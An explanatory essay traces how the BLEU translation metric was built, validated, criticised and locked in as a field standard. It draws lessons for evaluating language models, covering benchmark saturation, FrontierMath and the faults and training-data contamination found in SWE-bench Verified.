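# What the History of the BLEU Translation Metric Teaches About Evaluating Modern AI

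## What is BLEU, and what was it made to do?

BLEU is a method for scoring machine translation automatically. A program compares a system's output with one or more human translations of the same text, called *reference translations*, and counts the short word sequences they share. Scores range from 0 to 100, and a higher score means a closer match. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues at IBM introduced the method in *BLEU* (2002). It remained the field's default score for well over a decade, long after other researchers had documented its faults. Developers of language models likewise need quick, cheap scores for text whose quality only a careful reader can really judge, and translation research has a long record of working with such a score.

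A *metric* is a rule that turns outputs into a score. A *proxy* is an easily measured substitute for what one wants to know. BLEU is a metric used as a proxy for the judgment of human readers.

### Rating translations by hand

Before BLEU, translation systems were compared mostly by having people judge their output. John B. Carroll ran an early experiment of this kind for ALPAC, a committee that advised the US government on language processing. *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations* (1966) describes how he trained 36 raters and gave each one 144 sentences from six English translations of a Russian book, three by people and three by machines. The raters scored each sentence for intelligibility on a nine-point scale. They then read the original, or a careful English version of it, and scored how much it added to what they had understood from the translation. Raters who knew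 no Russian gave the human translations average intelligibility scores between 7.36 and 8.30, and the machine translations between 4.73 and 5.72.

The method worked, but each rater needed an hour of training and three 90-minute sessions. Together, the raters spent more than 160 hours rating six translations. Carroll concluded that the field still lacked an easy, reliable way to assess any given translation.

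ARPA, the US defense research agency, had the same trouble in the 1990s, when it wanted to compare three translation projects it was funding. In its 1992 evaluation, panels of professional translators spent an average of 26 minutes on each passage (White, O'Connell and Carlson, *Evaluation of Machine Translation*, 1993). The agency then tried raters who knew only English. They took 11 minutes per passage to judge *adequacy*, meaning how much of the content of a professional translation appeared in the output, and four minutes to judge *fluency*, meaning whether the output read as good English.

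The less demanding method soon took a lot of work too. *Evaluation in the ARPA Machine Translation Program* (White and O'Connell, 1994) reports that the 1993 round took eleven evaluators and more than 12,500 separate decisions. *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* (White, O'Connell and O'Mara, 1994) lists 30 evaluators and 23,060 data points for January 1994. The scores still varied with the evaluator, the text and the order of the texts in the booklet, so the organizers collected five times as many judgments per system in the next round.

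An agency can run an exercise like that once or twice a year. A developer who changes a system every day needs an answer the same day, and ratings of yesterday's output don't apply to today's. Papineni and colleagues wrote that an "evaluation bottleneck" was holding back research ideas. Reference translations can be reused. An earlier version of the paper, *Bleu* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2001), pointed out that they cost money only once and that each evaluation afterwards takes seconds.

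### The formula

BLEU works on *n-grams*, sequences of *n* consecutive words. For each length from one to four words, it calculates the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in a reference. This share is the *precision*, written $p_n$.

Plain precision is easy to fool. The output "the the the the the the the" consists entirely of a word found in the reference "The cat is on the mat", so its one-word precision would be 7/7. BLEU therefore *clips* the count: an n-gram earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in any single reference. "The" occurs twice in that reference, and the precision drops to 2/7. In full,

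$$p_n = \frac{\text{clipped n-gram matches, summed over all sentences}}{\text{n-grams in the output, summed over all sentences}}$$

BLEU then combines the four precisions into one number by taking their geometric mean, which is the fourth root of their product. Precision falls quickly as *n* grows, because long matches are much rarer than short ones, so an ordinary average would mostly reflect the single-word precision. Papineni and colleagues reasoned that single-word matches reflect adequacy and longer matches reflect fluency. They chose a maximum length of four words because it agreed best with their English-speaking raters, though three and five did about as well.

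Precision also has nothing to say about missing words. An output consisting only of "of the" can have perfect precision. The usual remedy is to measure *recall* as well, the share of the reference that the output recovers. With several references this goes wrong, since a good translation picks one wording and leaves the alternatives alone. BLEU uses a *brevity penalty* (BP) in its place. If $c$ is the total length of the output and $r$ the total length of the references, taking for each sentence the reference closest in length, then

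$$BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

and the score is

$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \times BP \times (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

The 2002 paper left out the factor of 100 and reported scores between 0 and 1.

### A worked example

Suppose the only reference is "the committee approved the new budget on Tuesday". One system produces "the committee approved the new budget on Monday", and another produces "on Tuesday the panel passed the new budget". Both outputs have eight words, like the reference, so neither receives a brevity penalty.

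| | "the committee approved the new budget on Monday" | "on Tuesday the panel passed the new budget" |
|---|---|---|
| One-word matches | 7/8 | 6/8 |
| Two-word matches | 6/7 | 3/7 |
| Three-word matches | 5/6 | 1/6 |
| Four-word matches | 4/5 | 0/5 |
| BLEU | 84.1 | 0 |

In the first column the four fractions multiply to exactly one half, and the fourth root of one half is 0.841. The output has the wrong day and scores 84.1. The paraphrase is correct, but it shares no four-word sequence with the reference, and a single zero in a geometric mean makes the whole score zero. (Many programs offer *smoothing*, which replaces a zero count with a small positive number. The paraphrase would then score above zero, though still far below the wrong answer.)

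A third output, "the committee approved the new budget", matches the reference perfectly at every n-gram length but is two words shorter. Its brevity penalty is $e^{-1/3}$, so it scores 71.7. Leaving out the day therefore lowers the score more than getting it wrong.

The example is unfair to BLEU in one respect. The program adds up matches over a whole test set, usually hundreds or thousands of sentences, before it divides, so one sentence without a four-word match barely changes the score. Papineni and colleagues acknowledged that scores for individual sentences would often differ from human judgment. For example, a system that writes "East Asian economy" is penalized heavily if every reference has "economy of East Asia". They argued that such accidents would cancel out in comparisons between systems, because every system is scored against the same references and those references come from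 several translators with different styles.

The case for BLEU rests mostly on that defense, which holds only if the accidents of the references hurt all the compared systems equally. The defense also became weaker in practice because researchers stopped using several references. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) reports that they had for some years been using only one per sentence. The 2002 paper had suggested that one might be enough in a large test set, provided the references did not all come from the same translator.

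A score also means little apart from its test set. Papineni and colleagues found that the same human translator scored 34.7 against four references and 25.7 against two. The texts, references and scoring rule together make up a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a way of scoring them.

### What the IBM group tested and claimed

BLEU stands for "bilingual evaluation understudy". Papineni and colleagues offered it as a substitute for skilled human judges when developers need quick or frequent evaluations, much as an understudy fills in for a lead actor who keeps the part. The 2001 version also called it a "virtual apprentice". In it, they acknowledged that people appreciate subtleties and stylistic variation better than machines do, but predicted that for the foreseeable future these would remain small effects compared with the other problems of machine translation.

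BLEU was a reasonable bet at the time. Its developers tested it on about 500 sentences from 40 Chinese news stories, using English translations by three commercial programs and two people, one of whom was a native speaker of neither language. Measured against two reference translations, the programs scored 5.3, 8.3 and 9.3, and the people scored 19.3 and 25.7.

Twenty raters, none of them professional translators, then scored all five versions of 50 randomly chosen sentences on a scale from 1 to 5. Ten were native English speakers who judged only how well the English read. The other ten were native Chinese speakers living in the United States. BLEU's correlation with the average ratings was 0.99 for the first group and 0.96 for the second, where 1 would mean that ratings rose with BLEU scores in an exact straight line. BLEU also ranked the two closest programs, which were one BLEU point apart,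 in the same order as both groups did.

Testing an evaluation method in this way, usually by checking its agreement with human ratings, is called *meta-evaluation*. The 0.99 correlation became the main evidence for BLEU, but it was calculated from only five data points, three for poor machine translations and two for much better human ones. Almost any measure that could distinguish human translations from the machine translations of that era would have produced a high correlation. Mathur and colleagues show how much outliers can raise a correlation, using data from the 2019 Conference on Machine Translation. For English to German, BLEU's correlation with human scores was 0.97 across 22 systems, but 0.81 without two outliers. For English to Kazakh, removing outliers lowered it from 0.85 to 0.58.

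The 2002 data contain a small warning of their own. BLEU put the two human translators more than six points apart, while the Chinese-speaking raters could not reliably tell them apart at all. (The English speakers did prefer the higher-scoring one.)

The IBM group had asked for a larger study, and others soon ran several. Doddington (2002), in *Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality Using N-gram Co-Occurrence Statistics*, compared BLEU with human ratings of translations from French, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese. For machine systems, the correlations were above 0.9 in every case except the fluency of translations from Japanese. The correlations were much lower for professional human translators, perhaps because the differences between professionals are too subtle for n-gram counts to detect. Coughlin (2003) compared BLEU with 124 human evaluations and found that they correlated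 closely when the data stayed the same or the files were large enough.

Turian, Shen and Melamed (2003) dissented in *Evaluation of Machine Translation and its Evaluation*, finding that a simpler measure based on single-word matches ranked systems more accurately than BLEU on their Chinese data. They also found that human judges agreed poorly with one another. In the worst pair, the two judges' adequacy scores for the same 227 sentences had a correlation of only 0.019. Part of any disagreement between BLEU and people is therefore noise in the human scores. The paper still concluded that automatic measures were even less reliable than human judges and very far from replacing them.

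Doddington records that by then the defense agency, since renamed DARPA, had commissioned the US standards institute NIST to build a scoring tool based on IBM's work, and that a version of the score had become the main measure in the agency's translation program.

### The 2006 critique

In 2006, Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn argued in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* that the field had come to rely on BLEU too much. Papers routinely claimed better translation based on a higher BLEU score, without showing any translated sentences. Their central claim was that a higher score is neither sufficient nor necessary for a real improvement in translation.

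The argument against sufficiency starts from the fact that BLEU checks word order only inside matching n-grams. One can cut an output wherever two neighboring words do not form a matching pair and shuffle the pieces without breaking any match, so the score cannot fall. An output of $k$ words with $b$ matching pairs has $k-b$ pieces, which have $(k-b)!$ possible orders. The paper's example has 18 words, counting punctuation, and 10 matching pairs, which gives 8!, or 40,320, orders. One of them begins "which will he was, when taken". Some sentences in a real competition entry had more than $10^{73}$ possible orders. The budget example has only two pieces, but swapping them gives "Monday the committee approved the new budget on", which also scores 84.1.

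No working system shuffles its output at random, and Callison-Burch and colleagues presented this as a theoretical point. They also noted that the number of orders shrinks as translations get closer to the reference. The count still shows how little a BLEU score constrains a translation. Readers would not rate all those versions equally, so two systems can have the same BLEU score and differ in quality, and a score can rise with no gain for the reader.

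NIST's 2005 evaluation of Arabic-to-English translation gave evidence that a better translation need not have a higher BLEU score. Human raters placed one entry first, and BLEU placed it sixth. English speakers who knew no Arabic had produced that entry by choosing among machine-made phrase translations and editing the result. Differences in BLEU accounted for 87% of the variation in adequacy ratings among the other six entries, but only 14% when this entry was included.

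Because their first test included a translation that was not purely machine-made, Callison-Burch and colleagues ran a second test, on French. They compared Systran, a commercial system built on linguistic rules, with two statistical systems that had learned phrase translations from the proceedings of the European Parliament. They gave one of the statistical systems so little training data that its BLEU score was only just above Systran's. Three judges then rated 300 sentences from each system, and their ratings showed that BLEU had greatly underestimated Systran. The test sentences came from the same proceedings, which probably helped the statistical systems match the references' phrasing, but IBM's defense of BLEU had assumed that the metric would not favor some systems over others in this way.

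The critique still supported using BLEU to track broad changes in a single system, to compare systems of similar design, and, until a better metric was available, to set a system's internal parameters. It advised against using BLEU to compare systems of radically different design.

Using the score to set parameters turns it into a target, and under *Goodhart's law* a measure tends to lose its value once people make it a target. The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. Most of the six automatic entries in the 2005 evaluation had been tuned to raise their BLEU scores. The entry that readers liked best had a low score, but this doesn't show what the tuning did, because that entry also differed from the automatic ones in many other ways, most importantly human editing.

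## Why did BLEU remain the default after better metrics existed?

Many researchers repeated and extended the 2006 critique. Kaitchup's newsletter article *12 Critical Flaws of BLEU* lists 37 papers from 2003 to 2022 that demonstrate BLEU's limits or its misuse. Over roughly the same years, researchers proposed more than a hundred replacements, many of which agreed better with human raters. Most authors kept using BLEU, and a growing majority reported no other metric. *Metric lock-in* is the continued use of a metric because others use it, even though better ones are available.

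### How common BLEU was

In *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) reviewed papers from the main conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) from 2010 to 2020. They selected the 769 that had "MT" or "translation" in the title and compared the quality of at least two systems. For each paper, they recorded by hand which automatic metrics it used and whether anyone had rated the translations. They also checked for significance tests, which became rarer after 2016, and for scores copied from earlier papers, which became more common.

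BLEU appeared in 98.8% of the papers, all but about nine, and the share hardly changed over the period. In 74.3% of the papers it was the only measure of quality, with no second metric and no human evaluation. For 2019 and 2020 alone, that figure was 82.1%. Earlier in the decade, authors had more often backed BLEU up with an older alternative such as TER or METEOR. (The survey counted a human evaluation only if it covered overall quality, so a paper whose raters had looked just for certain kinds of error could still fall into the BLEU-only group.)

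In the same period, researchers proposed at least 108 new metrics. They presented 29 at ACL conferences and the rest at the metrics task of WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, where organizers compare each metric with human ratings. Of the 108 metrics, 89% never appeared in an ACL conference paper on translation, except in the papers that proposed them. Only two, RIBES and chrF, appeared in more than two papers.

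The choice of metric could change a paper's conclusion. When Marie and colleagues rescored the Japanese-to-English entries from WMT 2020, the NiuTrans system led by 1.1 BLEU points, which most papers would have treated as a clear improvement. But Tohoku-AIP-NTT scored slightly higher on chrF, which compares sequences of characters instead of words, and human raters also ranked it first.

A later count, in *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements* (Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez, 2024), covered 345 translation papers from two of the ACL conferences between 2020 and 2023. BLEU appeared in 341 of them, again 98.8%. Only 36 used COMET, the most popular *learned metric*, meaning a neural network trained on human ratings to predict translation quality. "BLEU" was one of the search terms for paper titles, which may have raised its share slightly but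 can't account for a gap of that size.

### Why authors kept it

Marie and colleagues counted what authors did, but did not ask them why. So researchers' explanations are informed guesses, though some evidence bears on them.

The most obvious reason BLEU remained the default is comparability. An author who wants to show progress over earlier systems needs a score that earlier papers also reported. Rescoring the old systems with a better metric is often impossible because their translations are unavailable, and rebuilding the systems takes time. Marie and colleagues consider much of this comparability an illusion, because BLEU scores depend on details such as how a program splits text into words. In their tests, the same Japanese-to-English output scored from 25.5 to 27.8. But authors still had a reason to keep using BLEU as long as they believed the scores were comparable.

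Reviewers could also enforce the convention. One reviewer for the 2017 ACL conference was "rather suspicious" of a paper that gave METEOR scores and no BLEU. Marie and colleagues add that reviewers may ask authors to drop other metrics. A single quoted review doesn't show how common such demands were, but authors can't know who will review their paper, and including BLEU is an easy precaution.

Researchers also thought they knew what a difference in BLEU meant. They would call a one-point gain "small" or "significant" without running a test, but they didn't know how to interpret a gain of 0.02 on an unfamiliar metric. *Beyond Correlation* (Lo, Knowles and Goutte, 2023) argues that this lack of intuition held new metrics back. It points out that an intuitive interpretation had been one of four stated goals for new metrics since 2009, but most metric research studied correlation with human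 ratings, which can't provide one. It also found that the common rules of thumb about BLEU were unreliable.

Another reason was cost, which had been BLEU's advantage over human raters from the start. BLEU also works for practically any language with a reference translation, whereas learned metrics need training data. Cavalin and colleagues estimate that these metrics cover only about a hundred of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. BLEU may be a sensible choice for researchers working on the rest, whatever metric others in the field use.

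Cost and coverage explain why authors chose BLEU over human raters or COMET, but not why they chose it over chrF, which costs no more to run, needs no training data and doesn't depend on how a program splits text into words. SacreBLEU, a free scoring program that Matt Post introduced in 2018, can compute both BLEU and chrF. Yet chrF appeared in only 30 of the 345 recent papers.

BLEU had a head start of more than a decade over chrF. It was published in 2002, when the field had no established automatic metric, and DARPA soon adopted a version of it. Researchers reported BLEU scores in their papers, reviewers came to expect them, and the field learned to judge the size of an improvement in BLEU points.

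Inertia probably played a part as well. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) lists it among the reasons for BLEU's continued use, along with adequate performance, simplicity and robustness to new languages. The papers that Cavalin and colleagues examined contain a small sign of it. BLEU normally pools matches over the whole test set, but a researcher can instead score each sentence and take the average. Only ten of the 341 papers that used BLEU stated which method they had followed, and only one had averaged sentence scores. On data from WMT 2023, averaging raised BLEU's correlation with detailed human ratings from 0.43 to 0.78. That result comes from one year's data, and earlier researchers could not have known it, but most of them seem to have accepted their scoring program's default.

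### Path dependence

Economists have a theory of how an early lead can become permanent. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) calls a sequence of changes *path-dependent* when events far in the past, including accidents, can have an important influence on the outcome. His example is the typewriter keyboard. In the late 1860s and early 1870s, Christopher Latham Sholes rearranged the keys to stop the typebars from jamming, which produced a layout close to modern QWERTY. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival designs that avoided the jamming problem soon came on the market, some with more sensible layouts.

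Touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s, made QWERTY the standard. Its first teachers taught it on QWERTY machines. Employers bought the machines that trained typists could use, and learners chose the layout that employers owned. By the mid-1890s the industry was converging on QWERTY, just as the engineering reason for it was disappearing.

David attributes the lock-in to three conditions, and BLEU met versions of all of them. First, the parts of the system have to fit together. A keyboard must match a typist's training, and a BLEU score has to be comparable with the scores in earlier papers. Second, the system has to become cheaper or more useful for each user as more people join. Every paper that reported BLEU gave later authors another result to compare with. Third, some investments have to be hard to undo. Typists could not easily retrain, and researchers could not easily rescore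 translations that nobody had kept or replace the sense of what BLEU scores meant that they had spent years acquiring.

W. Brian Arthur worked out the general mechanism in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). He imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. At first, drivers choose more or less at random. Once one side happens to get far enough ahead, everyone joins it, though it may not be the better side. After that, a small incentive for individual drivers to switch would have no effect.

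*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) shows that a whole economy can settle on an inefficient technology in this way. Puffert's overview, *Path Dependence*, reproduces one of Arthur's examples. Technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter, and its value rises by 1 for every ten earlier adopters. Technology B starts at 4 but gains 3 for every ten. Each newcomer picks A because B has no users yet. After 90 adoptions, A is worth 19, while B would have been worth 31 if the same people had chosen it.

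The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis dispute this theory. They argued that the evidence for the rival Dvorak keyboard came from dubious experiments and that its real advantage was at most two to six percent. More generally, they expect people who can see a better outcome to find a way to reach it. The owner of technology B, for example, could sell it below cost to early adopters and recover the money later. As Puffert replies, people often can't foresee which technology will turn out better.

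The objection about the quality of the evidence is weaker for translation metrics, because WMT's organizers compared the alternatives with human ratings year after year. The proposed remedy is also harder to apply. Most metrics are free, so no owner would have profited from paying researchers to switch. Conference organizers and reviewers could have coordinated a switch, but reviewers were among those asking for BLEU.

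### A toy model of the choice

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that each author chooses one metric and receives

$$\text{payoff} = \text{validity} + 0.5 \times \text{share of colleagues using the same metric}$$

Validity here means how well the metric tracks the quality of translations. The old metric has a validity of 0.6 and the new one 0.8. If a share $s$ of colleagues use the old metric, an author does better by keeping it when

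$$0.6 + 0.5s > 0.8 + 0.5(1-s), \quad \text{that is, when } s > 0.7$$

| Share of colleagues using the old metric | Payoff from the old metric | Payoff from the new metric |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 70% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.85 | 1.05 |
| 0% | 0.60 | 1.30 |

When everyone uses the old metric, each author receives 1.1, and anyone who switches alone drops to 0.8. If they all switched together, each would receive 1.3. Staying with the old metric is therefore a *Nash equilibrium*, a situation in which nobody gains by changing course alone. The online notebook *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* points out that sticking with an old technology can be a Nash equilibrium even when it is not *Pareto-efficient*, that is, when another outcome would make at least one person better off and nobody worse off.

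Raising a new metric's correlation with human ratings may not gain it any users. Even if its validity were a perfect 1.0, authors would keep the old metric as long as more than 90% of their colleagues used it. Authors' expectations about whether others will switch matter more. If they expect a switch, they will choose based on how many colleagues they think will still use the old metric when their papers come out.

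The model also leaves out the option of reporting both metrics, which an author can do even though a typist has to settle on one keyboard. While everyone else uses the old metric, an author who reports both gets the validity of the new one and the comparability of the old one, or 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, minus a penalty for the extra work. That beats 1.1 as long as the penalty is less than 0.2. With SacreBLEU, adding chrF took almost no work. Yet the share of papers that relied on BLEU alone was higher in 2019 and 2020, after SacreBLEU came out, than over the whole period. The wish to stay comparable explains why authors kept reporting BLEU, but it doesn't explain why so many reported no other metric.

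### Did researchers want a better metric?

Authors may have given validity less weight than the model assumes. Ehud Reiter, a computer scientist at the University of Aberdeen, suspected this. His *Why do we still use 18-year old BLEU?* (2020) begins with a more charitable explanation, that researchers stayed with BLEU because they had so much evidence about when it works. New metrics would then face a chicken-and-egg problem, since nobody gathers evidence about a metric that nobody uses.

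Reiter had collected much of that evidence himself. For *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (2018), he searched the ACL's archive by title and found 34 papers that reported 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations. He treated BLEU like a surrogate endpoint in medicine. For example, researchers may measure the amount of virus in an AIDS patient's blood instead of survival if the two are closely related. Using a German health institute's criteria, he called a correlation of at least 0.85 high, 0.70 to 0.85 medium, and 0 to 0.70 low.

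BLEU's correlations with human evaluations were mostly medium or high when researchers compared whole translation systems, but poor for individual translated texts and for programs that generate text without translating it. Even for whole systems, the correlations varied widely. In ten years of WMT reports on news translation, they ranged from 0.12 in 2008 to 0.90 in 2013 for German to English, and from −0.43 to 0.83 for English to German. Only one of the 34 papers compared systems' BLEU scores with how well people performed a task using the output, and all its correlations were low or negative.

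Reiter concluded that the evidence supported using BLEU as a quick check while developing translation systems, but not as the main proof in a published paper that a method works.

In his 2020 essay, Reiter rejected the charitable explanation because many researchers used BLEU where the evidence advised against it, for instance to evaluate programs that generate text. A similar metric called ROUGE, proposed in 2003, also dominated research on automatic summaries, although the evidence for it was much weaker. Reiter suspected that researchers mostly wanted a metric that let them publish papers showing a 1% gain on some dataset. If so, whichever plausible metric a field adopts first will tend to persist, and established researchers will resist replacing a metric they have learned to score well on.

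In the toy model, this means that authors value validity so little that even trivial extra work outweighs it. That fits the large number of BLEU-only papers better than coordination alone does. But Reiter presented the idea as a suspicion, and the same behavior has more innocent explanations. An author who cares about quality may still fear that a second metric will contradict BLEU and give a reviewer something to object to. The parallel with ROUGE shows only that a metric can persist without good evidence.

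### The case for a common yardstick

Some of what looks like lock-in was a reasonable choice. If every group picked its favorite among 108 metrics, results would be hard to compare, and authors would be tempted to report whichever metric made their system look best. One shared metric with known faults may be more useful to readers than a collection of better ones that few of them understand. Liebowitz and Margolis make a similar argument in economics, that keeping an apparently inferior technology is efficient if the cost of switching exceeds the benefit.

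BLEU was also adequate for much of the work researchers did with it, since most of them were changing one system and checking whether the change helped. Kocmi and colleagues tested this use on a private dataset of 6,530 pairs of systems with human ratings. When one system was an improved version of the other, a two-point BLEU gain matched the human ranking about 90% of the time. For unrelated systems, the same difference matched it only about 55% of the time. The result supports the 2006 critique's advice to use BLEU on similar systems and Reiter's advice to use it during development.

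This defense doesn't cover the many papers that compared their system with another group's on BLEU alone. A common yardstick doesn't have to be the only one to be useful. Researchers could have kept BLEU for continuity and reported chrF next to it, with almost no extra work for themselves or their readers.

BLEU's standing weakened as neural networks took over translation and made its faults more obvious, and as learned metrics offered a stronger alternative. The title of WMT's 2022 metrics report, *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task*, also included the phrase "Stop Using BLEU". By 2024, according to Kocmi and colleagues, none of the several learned metrics had become the default, and some researchers still reported BLEU alongside them because they knew how to interpret its scores.

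## Do language-model benchmarks become locked in the way BLEU did?

Most language-model benchmarks don't last nearly as long as BLEU did. Developers now often abandon a leading test within a year or two, usually because the best models score close to the maximum or because someone has found the test faulty. Some scoring and reporting habits have outlasted the tests and resemble BLEU more closely.

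WMT's organizers prepared new test sets each year, but researchers kept scoring them with the same metric, BLEU. Language-model research could likewise get stuck on its ways of scoring and reporting answers, or it could get stuck on the test questions themselves.

### Which tests developers report

At the start of 2025, evaluators seemed stuck with old test questions. Reiter's *We need better LLM benchmarks* (2025) criticized three aging tests that Amazon's evaluation of its Nova models and Stanford's HELM-Lite suite still reported. These were MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions; GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems; and MATH, a set of competition problems. Many models scored close to 90% on MMLU, which may have been the highest score possible because its answer key contains errors. GSM8K had been on the web for years, so models could have trained on it. Both suites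 also used BLEU for translation, although Amazon added COMET.

Two suites are a small sample, and a wider count shows much less concentration than in translation research. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found 190 different benchmarks in 61 evaluation reports that major developers released between January 2022 and November 2025. A few of those benchmarks could still have appeared in almost every report, because the total doesn't show how often each one was used.

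By late 2026 the prominent tests had changed. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November with a table of fourteen benchmarks (Vonk, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*). Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, highlights FrontierCode 2.0 and FrontierSWE v2 for programming, AutomationBench for business processes and AA-Briefcase for office work. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) also mentions FrontierCode 2.0, along with tests of scientific, legal and other professional work. Neither Franzen nor Newsroom America mentions any of Reiter's three tests.

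FrontierCode shows how fast a new test can spread. It measures whether a model's code is good enough for the maintainers of a software project to accept. The software company Cognition published the second version on October 27, 2026, and both Anthropic and OpenAI reported scores on it within three weeks. chrF, by contrast, was still rare in translation papers years after its introduction. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives scores for six models on both versions:

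| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

Cognition replaced the old version when the best of these models had only just passed 50%. The gap between the highest and lowest scores then grew from 7.6 points to 21.6, and SWE-2 fell from third place to last. The harder tasks separated the models better, but new scores can no longer be compared with old ones.

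### How common saturation is

A benchmark reaches *saturation* when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Akhtar and colleagues measured this for 60 text-based benchmarks. They took the scores of the top five models on each and compared the gap between first and fifth place with the uncertainty expected from a limited number of questions. If $s_1$ and $s_5$ are the two scores, as fractions, and $n$ is the number of questions, then

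$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{n^{0.5}}}}, \qquad \text{saturation index} = e^{-R^2}$$

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty, and close to 0 when the gap is large. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning an index of at least 0.7. Among benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were already saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The trend with age was not statistically significant on its own.

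The count of 29 depends heavily on one choice in the formula. The usual statistical formula divides by $n$, but Akhtar and colleagues divided by $\sqrt{n}$ so that a few very large tests would not dominate the results. For a benchmark with 500 questions, where the top five models range from 90% down to 86%, dividing by $\sqrt{n}$ gives an index of 0.84, which is high saturation, while dividing by $n$ gives 0.02, which is low. When Akhtar and colleagues tried the usual formula, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. The benchmarks' ranking by saturation changed much less, so the study is better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated.

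The index also doesn't measure how close the models are to a perfect score. Five models that all score around 30% can produce a high value. Akhtar and colleagues call this *stagnation*, and better models may spread the scores out again.

When a model saturates a benchmark and no harder test is ready, its ability becomes difficult to measure. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a software task would take a human if the model completes tasks of that length about half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could do nearly all the tasks METR had, so the result set a reasonable lower limit on its ability but only a loose upper limit.

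### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. A program can check the answer to each problem. In a survey about progress in 2025, the starting score was 2%, or 24% after OpenAI released its o3 model. The median forecast for the end of that year was 40%, and Epoch AI puts the actual result at 40.7%.

Forecasts that looked further ahead did worse. In August 2025, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, joined a forecasting panel and predicted 32% by the end of 2026, which was more optimistic than most of the panel. Todd (2026) recounts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that models had reached 94% by September 2026, and that he had not expected 97% until 2030. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest set of problems.

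High scores on FrontierMath coincided with real mathematical ability. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems, although Todd had thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. FrontierMath's saturation mostly meant that the models had mastered the material, which Akhtar and colleagues count as a success for a benchmark.

Epoch AI has since introduced a successor. Burnham, in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, describes 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A system must prove or disprove each statement within a fixed budget. When the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose the problems, none had a known solution that a model could have memorized.

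Another project, First Proof, releases research-level questions in batches, much as WMT released new texts. The best model solved six or seven of the ten questions in the second batch, according to *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026).

### SWE-bench Verified and contamination

The programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified also went out of favor, but for worse reasons. Its tasks come from twelve open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a bug and the code from before the fix, and must change the code so that hidden tests pass. The original SWE-bench appeared in 2023. For the Verified version of August 2024, three software engineers checked each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500.

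Eighteen months later OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. Some hidden tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. For example, one required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the problem description. Other tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

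The second reason was *contamination*, the presence of test items in a model's training data. The projects are public, so the original repairs are on the web, where AI developers collect training text. A model trained on a repair may reproduce it, or may reproduce a detail that the hidden tests require. OpenAI noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that its staff considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description didn't explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter.

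OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies, with up to 15 turns for each problem. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the task. This proves that the models had been exposed to those problems, but OpenAI did not estimate how many points the exposure had added to their scores.

A later result makes the score even harder to interpret. OpenAI's audit found faults in about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16.4%. R&D World (2026) lists a June score of 95.5% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which means it failed only about 22 problems. Even if all of those were faulty, the model must have passed about 60 that OpenAI had described as extremely difficult or impossible. The model may have remembered the repairs or become good at guessing what programmers would name things, or OpenAI's reviewers may have been too strict.

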